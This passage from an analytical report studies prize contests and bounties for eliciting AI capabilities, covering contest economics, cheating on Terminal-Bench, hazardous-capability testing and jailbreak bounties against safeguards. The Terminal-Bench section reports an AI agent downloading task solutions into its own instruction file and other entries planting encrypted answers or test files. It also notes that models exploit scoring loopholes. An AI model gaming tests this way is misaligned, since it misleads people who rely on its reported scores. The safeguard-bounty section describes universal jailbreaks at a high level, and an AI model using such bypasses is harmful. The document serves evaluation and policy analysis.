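The institute has since bought outside work by ordinary contract. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), a notice from AISI's parent department, records a £5 million award to Rethink Priorities UK after 18 organisations had bid, enough for 333 bounties at the top of the advertised range. The notice contains nothing about the bounty, so it isn't evidence that the bounty disappointed. A contract suits the weeks of debugging that elicitation often takes because it pays for hours whether or not they produce a better score, while someone working for a prize may earn nothing for them.

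### How many entrants to want

Each extra entrant in a contest adds another chance of an exceptional result, but also lowers everyone else's chance of winning and so their incentive to work hard. Terwiesch and Xu (2008) model both effects together in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*.

Suppose entrants work by trial and error, making many attempts and submitting the best one. They are all equally skilled, want only the money, and only the winner gets paid. An entrant's chance of winning is then its share of all the attempts anyone makes. Each entrant adds attempts until one more would cost more than it adds in expected winnings. With a prize *A* and *n* entrants, each spends

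*A*(*n* − 1)/*n*²

on attempts. For a prize of $7,500, the amounts are:

| Entrants | Spending by each | Spending by all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1,875 | $3,750 |
| 5 | $1,200 | $6,000 |
| 10 | $675 | $6,750 |
| 20 | $356 | $7,125 |

Total spending rises with the number of entrants but never reaches the value of the prize. Under these assumptions, a $7,500 prize could not have led CAI's makers to do $25,000 of work, which also suggests that they had other motives.

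Entering also has a fixed cost, which covers work such as reading the rules and connecting an agent to the contest's system. If that cost is *F*, a prize of *A* can support at most √(*A*/*F*) entrants. With a fixed cost of $300, a $7,500 prize supports five entrants. Supporting ten would take a $30,000 prize or a fixed cost of $75. An organiser with little money should therefore work on making entry easy, as Palisade did with its choice of challenges for AI vs. Humans.

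Whether an organiser should want many entrants depends on what they hope to learn. Terwiesch and Xu find that if only the best result matters, open entry is always best for trial-and-error problems and often best for other kinds. If the average result matters, it may be better to limit entry. In elicitation, the best score achieved without cheating gives the highest lower bound on what the model can do, which favours open entry. But an organiser who wants to know how far a typical competent team falls short needs every team to try hard, and would do better with a few well-paid teams.

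The model also suggests that elicitation work is more worth sending outside when it needs expertise or a new idea, because a large field may include someone who knows something the organiser doesn't. An organiser can do trial and error itself, for instance by running a scaffold a hundred times or testing fifty wordings of a prompt, so outsiders help with that only if they are cheaper. In the ARC-AGI-3 dispute, the decisive step was noticing that the scaffold threw away the AI model's reasoning, which thousands of extra runs with that scaffold would not have revealed.

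*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested the trade-off on 9,661 small contests run by TopCoder, a company that holds programming competitions. TopCoder divided competitors into online rooms of up to 20 people, gave every room the same problems, and ranked people within each room. The paper could therefore compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem, while adjusting for competitors' skill.

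| Type of problem | Change in average score per extra competitor | Change in top score per extra competitor |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| Draws on one field of knowledge | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Draws on several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

On problems from one field, which usually have a standard solution, adding competitors lowered even the winning score. On problems that combined several fields, where the best approach was less clear, the winning score rose by 2.2 points. That rise may be due to chance, since the standard errors on the two figures behind it are 2.4 and 3.1, but the difference between the two types of problem is statistically significant.

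The average score fell by a similar amount in contests without a cash prize, so rivalry seems to discourage people who compete for status too. TopCoder's competitors had reason to care about status because companies such as Google and Microsoft encouraged some job applicants to get a rating.

For elicitation, these results favour a few funded teams when a test resembles older ones and the likely improvements are known: better tools, longer histories and more attempts. They favour an open contest when nobody knows what kind of scaffold will work, as with ARC-AGI-3 in its first months. But the evidence is indirect, because TopCoder's competitors worked alone for 75 minutes, while an AI prize contest can run for months. Entrants also often copy each other's code, so each extra entrant probably adds less than the model predicts.

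### Cheating on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks, also works as a permanent contest between scaffolds, with publicity instead of cash as the prize. Snorkel's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* explains that each pairing of a scaffold and a model gets its own row on the leaderboard. The scoring software checks only the final state of the computer environment, not the commands that led to it, so an agent that copies a solution scores as well as one that works it out.

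In March 2026 a competitor took apart the software of the entry then in first place. Monk Z (2026), in *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench*, reported finding disguised code, and wrote that someone had deleted key parts of the package from public view afterwards. Monk Z was hardly neutral, having built a rival agent that had topped the leaderboard twice. But the organisers confirm that there was cheating. Terminal-Bench lists these cases:

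- OB-1, from OpenBlock, contained encrypted solutions. The organisers removed it, and OpenBlock publicly apologised. An earlier OB-1 entry had changed the time limits, which OpenBlock claimed not to know was cheating.
- Pilot, from QuantFlow, uploaded each task's test files while setting up its agent. QuantFlow called this an accident. The organisers removed the entry and invited QuantFlow to resubmit.
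- ForgeCode's agent starts each task by writing itself a file of instructions. In several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in the file. The organisers rescored those runs.

These cases differ in how much the entrants were to blame. ForgeCode's makers may not have known what their agent was doing, and AI models also exploit scoring loopholes in tests where nobody is competing. Regardless of blame, a false success means that people using the leaderboard can't treat the best score as a lower bound on what models can do.

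The top score is also the number most vulnerable to cheating. If each of 100 entrants has a 1% chance of submitting an entry that beats every honest entry by cheating, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. One such entry would barely change the average, but it would replace the top score. Taking the best of many entries therefore makes an open contest more likely to find a better method, but also more likely to produce a misleading result.

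### Other ways a prize distorts the result

Entrants can gain a misleadingly high score without breaking any rule. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, which corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons against an equally good model. Real trials on the site found gains even when the versions were identical, so part of the advantage was luck. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers can also fit a model to the format and topics popular on the leaderboard. A scaffold tuned to one leaderboard for months may likewise do much worse on a real task.

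A prize also gives entrants a reason to keep their methods secret, at least until the contest ends. If the winner never publishes, others learn that a higher score is possible but not how to reach it, and they can't try the method on the next model. A fixed prize gives a team with a large lead little reason to keep improving, so the winning score may be lower than that team could have reached.

### Rules that would make prizes more informative

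Hidden tasks, like those in AIMO 3 and the ARC Prize competition, are the best defence against entries that store solutions or are tuned to the tasks. But the organiser has to pay to run every entry, and outsiders can't check the tasks for mistakes.

Repeated runs reduce the role of luck and may make entrants work harder. In Terwiesch and Xu's model of a contest with unpredictable judging, each entrant's effort is inversely proportional to the randomness in the results, because effort has less effect on who wins when luck matters more. Averaging four independent runs halves run-to-run noise. If that were the only randomness, each entrant would put in about twice as much effort for the same prize, as long as entering remained worthwhile.

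Requiring winners to publish their methods, as ARC Prize does, lets other people look for cheating and reuse what works. But it also gives companies that sell their scaffolds a strong reason not to enter, and these may be the companies the organiser most wants to attract. A licence like the one AISI offered could be a compromise. The organiser would inspect the scaffold in confidence and keep the right to run it, and the company could keep selling it.

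Organisers could also pay for improvement over the best known score. Terwiesch and Xu find that rewards tied to performance work better than fixed prizes for several kinds of problem, mainly when there are few entrants, as in most elicitation contests so far. If the best known score is 50% and the organiser pays $1,000 for each point above it, a team that reaches 58% earns $8,000 and still has a reason to try for 60%. The organiser should base the payment on a team's average score over fresh runs. Otherwise, if run-to-run noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the luckiest of 100 entries that are no better than the previous best would score about 55% and collect $5,000.

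If nobody claims such a bounty, the score may be close to the ceiling, or the prize may have been too small to attract a serious attempt. Organisers can help readers tell which by asking entrants to register beforehand and to report their hours and computing costs even if they fail. An unclaimed prize is some evidence that the score is near the ceiling only if people worked on it, for example if five experienced teams spent a month without any gain.

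A developer could fund this kind of bounty on its own published scores. If it promised $10,000 for each percentage point that outsiders added to its score on a hacking test, and they raised the score from 40% to 55%, it would owe $150,000. The promise would give the developer a financial reason to elicit the model's capabilities properly before publishing, an incentive that tests of dangerous capabilities usually lack. Someone else would have to set the rules, because the developer could otherwise avoid paying by allowing outsiders too little compute to beat its score.

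## Why hazardous capabilities are hard to test in open contests

A developer offering that kind of bounty on a hacking test can publish practice tasks, let anyone enter and have software check the results, but it could do none of this safely for a test of biological weapons knowledge. Open contests bring in more teams than any other kind of comparison, but they are hardest to hold for the capabilities that would be most harmful to underestimate.

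### Obstacles to an open contest

A good test of a dangerous skill can help people learn it. To write one, specialists break a harmful project into steps, work out which steps are hard and record what a correct answer looks like. That list would be useful to someone attempting the project even without an AI model, which makes it an information hazard (true information that could help people cause harm). Keeping the answers secret removes only part of the hazard, because entrants need to know their scores. Repeated submissions are harmless in a mathematics contest such as AIMO 3, which allowed 42, but in a contest on hazardous capabilities, entrants could use the scores to work out which ideas are right.

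Organisers couldn't publish the winning methods either. On Terminal-Bench, a rival found signs of cheating by taking apart the leading entry's software. If entries are secret, only the organiser can inspect them, and readers have to trust a summary. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a confidential exercise in which two experts in pandemic science used a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards to look for ideas for biological threats. They worked in a secure setting and shared no details outside the testing group. OpenAI published their overall verdict, that the model was weak at devising new threats, but withheld the findings because they could draw attention to harmful ideas. Other teams therefore can't check the experts' prompts or try to improve on them.

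Entrants would also need a model that doesn't refuse the task. In the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an independent biosecurity evaluator, the version without safeguards scored 69.8% on one sensitive biology task. Another version, with its outer filters off but its trained refusals intact, refused every request, so someone who had only that version would have recorded no successes.

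Safeguards can also hide a model's hacking skill from contest entrants. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card reports that the model completed 2.4% of requests to build a working demonstration of an attack under ordinary access, and 92% under a programme for approved defenders. The test measures whether safeguards get in the way of defensive work, so neither figure estimates the most the model can do. But an entrant with an ordinary account could easily have mistaken the 2.4% for a lack of skill.

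Testers can leave refused questions out of the score, as SecureBio does, but the result is still somewhat uncertain. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 30 of the other 60 right. Its raw score is 30% and its corrected score is 50%. Without refusals, it could have scored anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on how many of the 40 it could answer. If it mostly refuses the hardest questions, the corrected score is too high. Partial refusals are even harder to count. In some runs, GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and continued helping.

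Entrants could try to get past a model's refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt or technique that defeats its safeguards. But Riegler and colleagues cite research in which jailbroken models lost up to 92% of their accuracy on reasoning tasks. A contest that relied on jailbreaks could therefore badly underestimate what an unrestricted version of the model could do. Entrants can train the refusals out of an open-weight model, but the result may be weak evidence about a stronger closed one.

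The public often can't use the strongest models. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. In September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company planned to release GPT-6 Astra but initially limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers. Access can also disappear at short notice, even partway through a contest. In June 2026 a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by switching both off for every customer. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, about three weeks after it took effect.

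Finally, a realistic test may need a laboratory, legal permission or expert judges. A biology project can take weeks of physical work, and breaking into a real company's network is a crime without the owner's consent. Judging is a bottleneck even when the model only has to write an answer. If a specialist needed an hour per entry, grading 4,000 teams, as in AIMO 3, would take about two years of full-time work.

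Using AI judges instead can lead to harmless answers being counted as harmful. Riegler and colleagues made 225 attempts to get harmful answers from Claude Sonnet 4, and an AI judge counted 40% of them as successes. A researcher who read those answers found no usable harmful content in any of them. The judge had often given credit to well-organised refusals. Only one person read the answers, but three automated graders using a stricter rubric also rated Claude's answers as much less harmful than those of GPT-4o, the other model tested. A content filter kept one of those graders from scoring 51 of the 450 answers.

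### Why hacking is a partial exception

Hacking contests avoid most of these obstacles. Organizers plant the flaws, so publishing a solution doesn't put real systems at risk, and software can check the flags that teams submit. The contests also had rules, audiences and experienced players before AI teams entered.

Automatic checking also works for tasks closer to real attacks. In one test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI ran each attack against the flawed version of a program, a version with that flaw repaired, and the newest version. Comparing the results helps show that a crash came from the intended flaw, although an AI judge still reviewed the submissions.

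Outside teams can therefore produce plenty of evidence on hacking. In the same system card, Irregular found Sol about as good as GPT-5.5 or slightly better, while AISI found it stronger. Sol completed AISI's 32-step network attack in 7 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference falls just short of statistical significance, so the two teams' conclusions are compatible.

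The exception gets narrower as the tests become more realistic. One of Irregular's tests uses current commercial software and hardware instead of planted flaws, and Sol solved 19 of its 197 challenges. Some of the solutions involved previously unknown flaws in widely used systems. Publishing the winning entries from an open contest of this kind would reveal how to attack those systems before their makers had fixed them.

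AI cryptanalysis has already moved from contest puzzles to serious designs. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported two attacks. One greatly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other improved on earlier attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use.

Outsiders could check the HAWK result easily. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result only makes an attack faster. Researchers may need a formal proof to check the speedup, and experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

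In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that by December researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public. Newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. The companies restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, which suggests how long a published attack could remain useful.

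This was close to an independent comparison, since two teams with different models both succeeded. But outsiders don't know how many weaknesses each company found or how many were the same, so they can't estimate how many remain. For example, if each company had found three, the capture-recapture formula would give a total of three if all were the same, but nine if only one was. Publishing code to prove the result, as with HAWK, could give attackers a working method.

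Partial secrecy has its own drawbacks. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Potential attackers also learned from the announcement that there was something to find. Still, withholding the methods seems right while so many systems depend on the older cryptography, even though it prevents any public check of how thoroughly the companies tested their models.

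### Bounties that test safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outsiders to attack their models' defences against biological misuse. These safeguard bounties reward getting past the refusals and filters that keep users from abilities the model may already have. They are easy to confuse with elicitation bounties, which reward showing how well a model can perform, because both offer money for getting dangerous-looking output.

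Most of the top prizes are for a universal jailbreak, one method that works across many forbidden questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), for example, required a single prompt that would make the model answer five biosafety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. Its terms did not reward a better scaffold or a deeper answer.

| Bounty | Task | Reward | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
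| Anthropic, February 2025 | pass eight levels of questions | $55,000 paid to four teams | 339 participants |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | universal jailbreak of unreleased filters | up to $25,000 | invitation, open to applications |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | ten questions with one prompt | $25,000 | invitation or application |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | the same, without triggering moderation | $25,000 | invitation or application |
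| OpenAI, April 2026 | five questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000 | invitation or application |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | universal jailbreak of a preset biosafety challenge | $50,000 | application |

OpenAI's rules have changed little since its *Bio bug bounty* (2025). The next round, *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025), added the condition about moderation. Both rounds also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several prompts. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the scheme a continuing private programme. Applicants must give their name, affiliation and experience, already have a ChatGPT account, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under the April terms, that agreement covered every prompt, output, finding and communication. OpenAI doubled the reward in July but did not disclose in the announcement whether anyone had won the earlier one.

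Anthropic has used both smaller invited groups and a larger challenge. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) says the May round was invitation-only so that the company could respond quickly to submissions. Participants then moved on to a similar programme for Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bounty in which 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by filters, answer ten forbidden queries. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* covers the February challenge, which the bug bounty company ran with Anthropic. Participants sent more than 300,000 chat messages. One of the four paid teams passed every level with a universal jailbreak, another had a borderline case, and two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Next-generation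 Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the filters cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% in tests.

These numbers are useful evidence about the filters, but they are almost no evidence of Claude's underlying capability on weapons topics. If nobody wins a safeguard bounty, the model behind the filter could be strong or weak on those topics. A win shows that users can get answers to the chosen questions despite the filter, but the organisers presumably picked questions that the unguarded model could answer. A win also doesn't show what the model could do with tools, a better scaffold and a month of work.

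The two kinds of test overlap when the organiser also measures how well a jailbroken model performs. OpenAI had four private firms attack GPT-6 Astra's safeguards and planned to check how much hacking ability survived each serious jailbreak. None of the firms found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, so their work mostly tested the safeguards. Anthropic has drafted a scale for hacking jailbreaks that, as Riegler and colleagues describe it, scores a jailbreak zero if a public tool can produce an equivalent result. Applying such a scale requires estimating what both the jailbroken model and the public tools can do.

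### What restricted tests lose

The most direct substitute for an open contest is to admit only vetted teams bound by confidentiality, who can then use an unrestricted model on the real test. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra this way, choosing its own methods with some elicitation advice from OpenAI. Despite the confidentiality, it published an unfavorable finding that an early version with the outer filters off refused only 2.1% of requests on the sensitive biology task, where previous models had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied a corrected version after SecureBio reported this.

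Vetting reduces the number of testers and makes them more alike. Asking applicants for their affiliation and experience might have kept out the individual who came uninvited to Palisade's first contest and tied for the most challenges solved. OpenAI prefers red-teaming firms that have worked on several of its launches, because they know its systems and can refine their attacks. This experience makes each firm better at the job, but it probably also gives the firms more habits in common. Vetted teams still have limited time. SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after first getting access.

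Governments could instead have several cleared teams test the same model separately. These teams can use secret information about real threats, and their governments can give them legal permission and secure laboratories. Some of this is already in place. The US and UK institutes both work with OpenAI, and AISI has red-teamed OpenAI's biological safeguards since May 2025. But that red-teaming tests safeguards rather than capabilities, and two institutes that share methods are not fully independent checks. Governments would do better to keep their teams apart until each has recorded a score. Even then, there would be only a handful of teams because few people can get clearance, and the public would probably see only a summary.

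Harmless proxy tasks let many more people take part. According to the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, as quoted by Turner, Sequitur Research built a simulated laboratory in which the model had to modify the DNA of three benign organisms. It had to design the experiment, run the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. The real work would have taken several weeks. Organisers could offer a task like this to anyone and have software do at least some of the grading.

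A simulated laboratory is less realistic than a real one because it contains only the problems that its programmers thought of. This one also assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility that few misusers would have. OpenAI hasn't yet decided what score on it would be worrying. Different proxies can also suggest different levels of risk. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, against an expert baseline of 21.6%, yet the two pandemic experts found it weak at inventing threats. Both results could be right, because troubleshooting known laboratory methods and thinking of new dangers are different abilities. The pandemic experts also used minimal prompts to imitate an adversary without specialist knowledge, so they weren't trying to elicit the model's best performance.

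Making a proxy task more realistic also makes it more hazardous. If success on a harmless task reliably predicts success on the dangerous one, a scaffold that does well on the harmless task will probably help with the dangerous one. An organiser can reduce the danger by choosing a task less similar to the dangerous one, but the score is then a weaker measure of the dangerous capability.

The remaining option is to hold an open contest on a related skill and run the winning scaffolds privately on the dangerous test. AISI set up its 2024 scaffold bounty to make this possible. The outside teams never see the dangerous tasks, and the institute benefits from several different designs.

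But those teams never see how their scaffolds fail on the dangerous tasks. Many of the gains in the hacking re-runs came from reading failed attempts and fixing their causes. The institute's staff would have to do this alone, and anything they overlooked would lower every scaffold's score. A scaffold's performance may also not carry over well to other tasks. CAI and Palisade's Claude Code tied in their first hacking contest, but CAI did far better in the second. An institute that had taken only one of them from the first contest could have picked the weaker one, so it should take several.

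Some evidence suggests that methods can carry over from benchmark tasks to real software. Riegler and colleagues describe AgentFlow, a system that automatically rewrites a scaffold to improve its results. Its developers used it on a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks and on a real web browser. Using an open-weight model, it found ten previously unknown flaws in the browser, and the browser's maker confirmed all of them. The search took a lot of computing, running for seven days on 192 processors. The result also shows the danger, since a method that works on ordinary benchmark tasks can find serious weaknesses in software that people use.

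### Whether contests spread dangerous methods

The main objection to public elicitation contests is that they pay skilled people to make models better at hazardous tasks, and if a contest publishes their work, anyone can use it. A good scaffold can often run on the next model too, so it may become more dangerous without further work. Some critics think public testing of this kind has no good outcome, because testers who do a poor job give false reassurance and those who do a good job advance the capability they were worried about.

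Defenders of contests reply that capable misusers will find the methods anyway, and that without contests only the evaluators won't know them. In their December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar case for cryptographic research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

This reply is convincing about states and well-funded criminals, who can hire their own specialists. It is much weaker for people who intend harm but lack the skill, because a published scaffold that works with simple instructions may make up for that. The risk also depends on what is already for sale. Companies compete to build hacking agents, so another hacking contest adds little to what attackers could get. Nobody openly sells a scaffold for biological weapons work, so a public contest could create the first good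 one.

The case for openness also depends on how quickly defenders can respond. It is strongest for flaws like those in a browser, which its maker can repair once someone reports them, so finding them early helps the public. Replacing cryptography takes much longer, and the case is weakest in biology, where a new threat may have no quick remedy.

The reply also leaves out the option of a restricted contest, from which evaluators could learn much of what they would learn from an open one. In the earlier bell-curve example, going from 7 teams to 14 raised the expected best score by only about 3.5 points. If opening a biology contest to the public only doubled the number of serious teams, a gain of that size would hardly justify giving everyone the tasks and methods. The gain could be much larger if the vetted teams shared a blind spot that an unknown outsider didn't have. Organisers could look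 for such outsiders in open contests on harmless skills and invite the most original ones to apply for vetting.

Safeguard bounties raise a milder version of the question, because a published jailbreak may work on several companies' models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI broadly welcomed these bounties but warned that handling the reports could take a lot of work. They left open how public such programmes should be.
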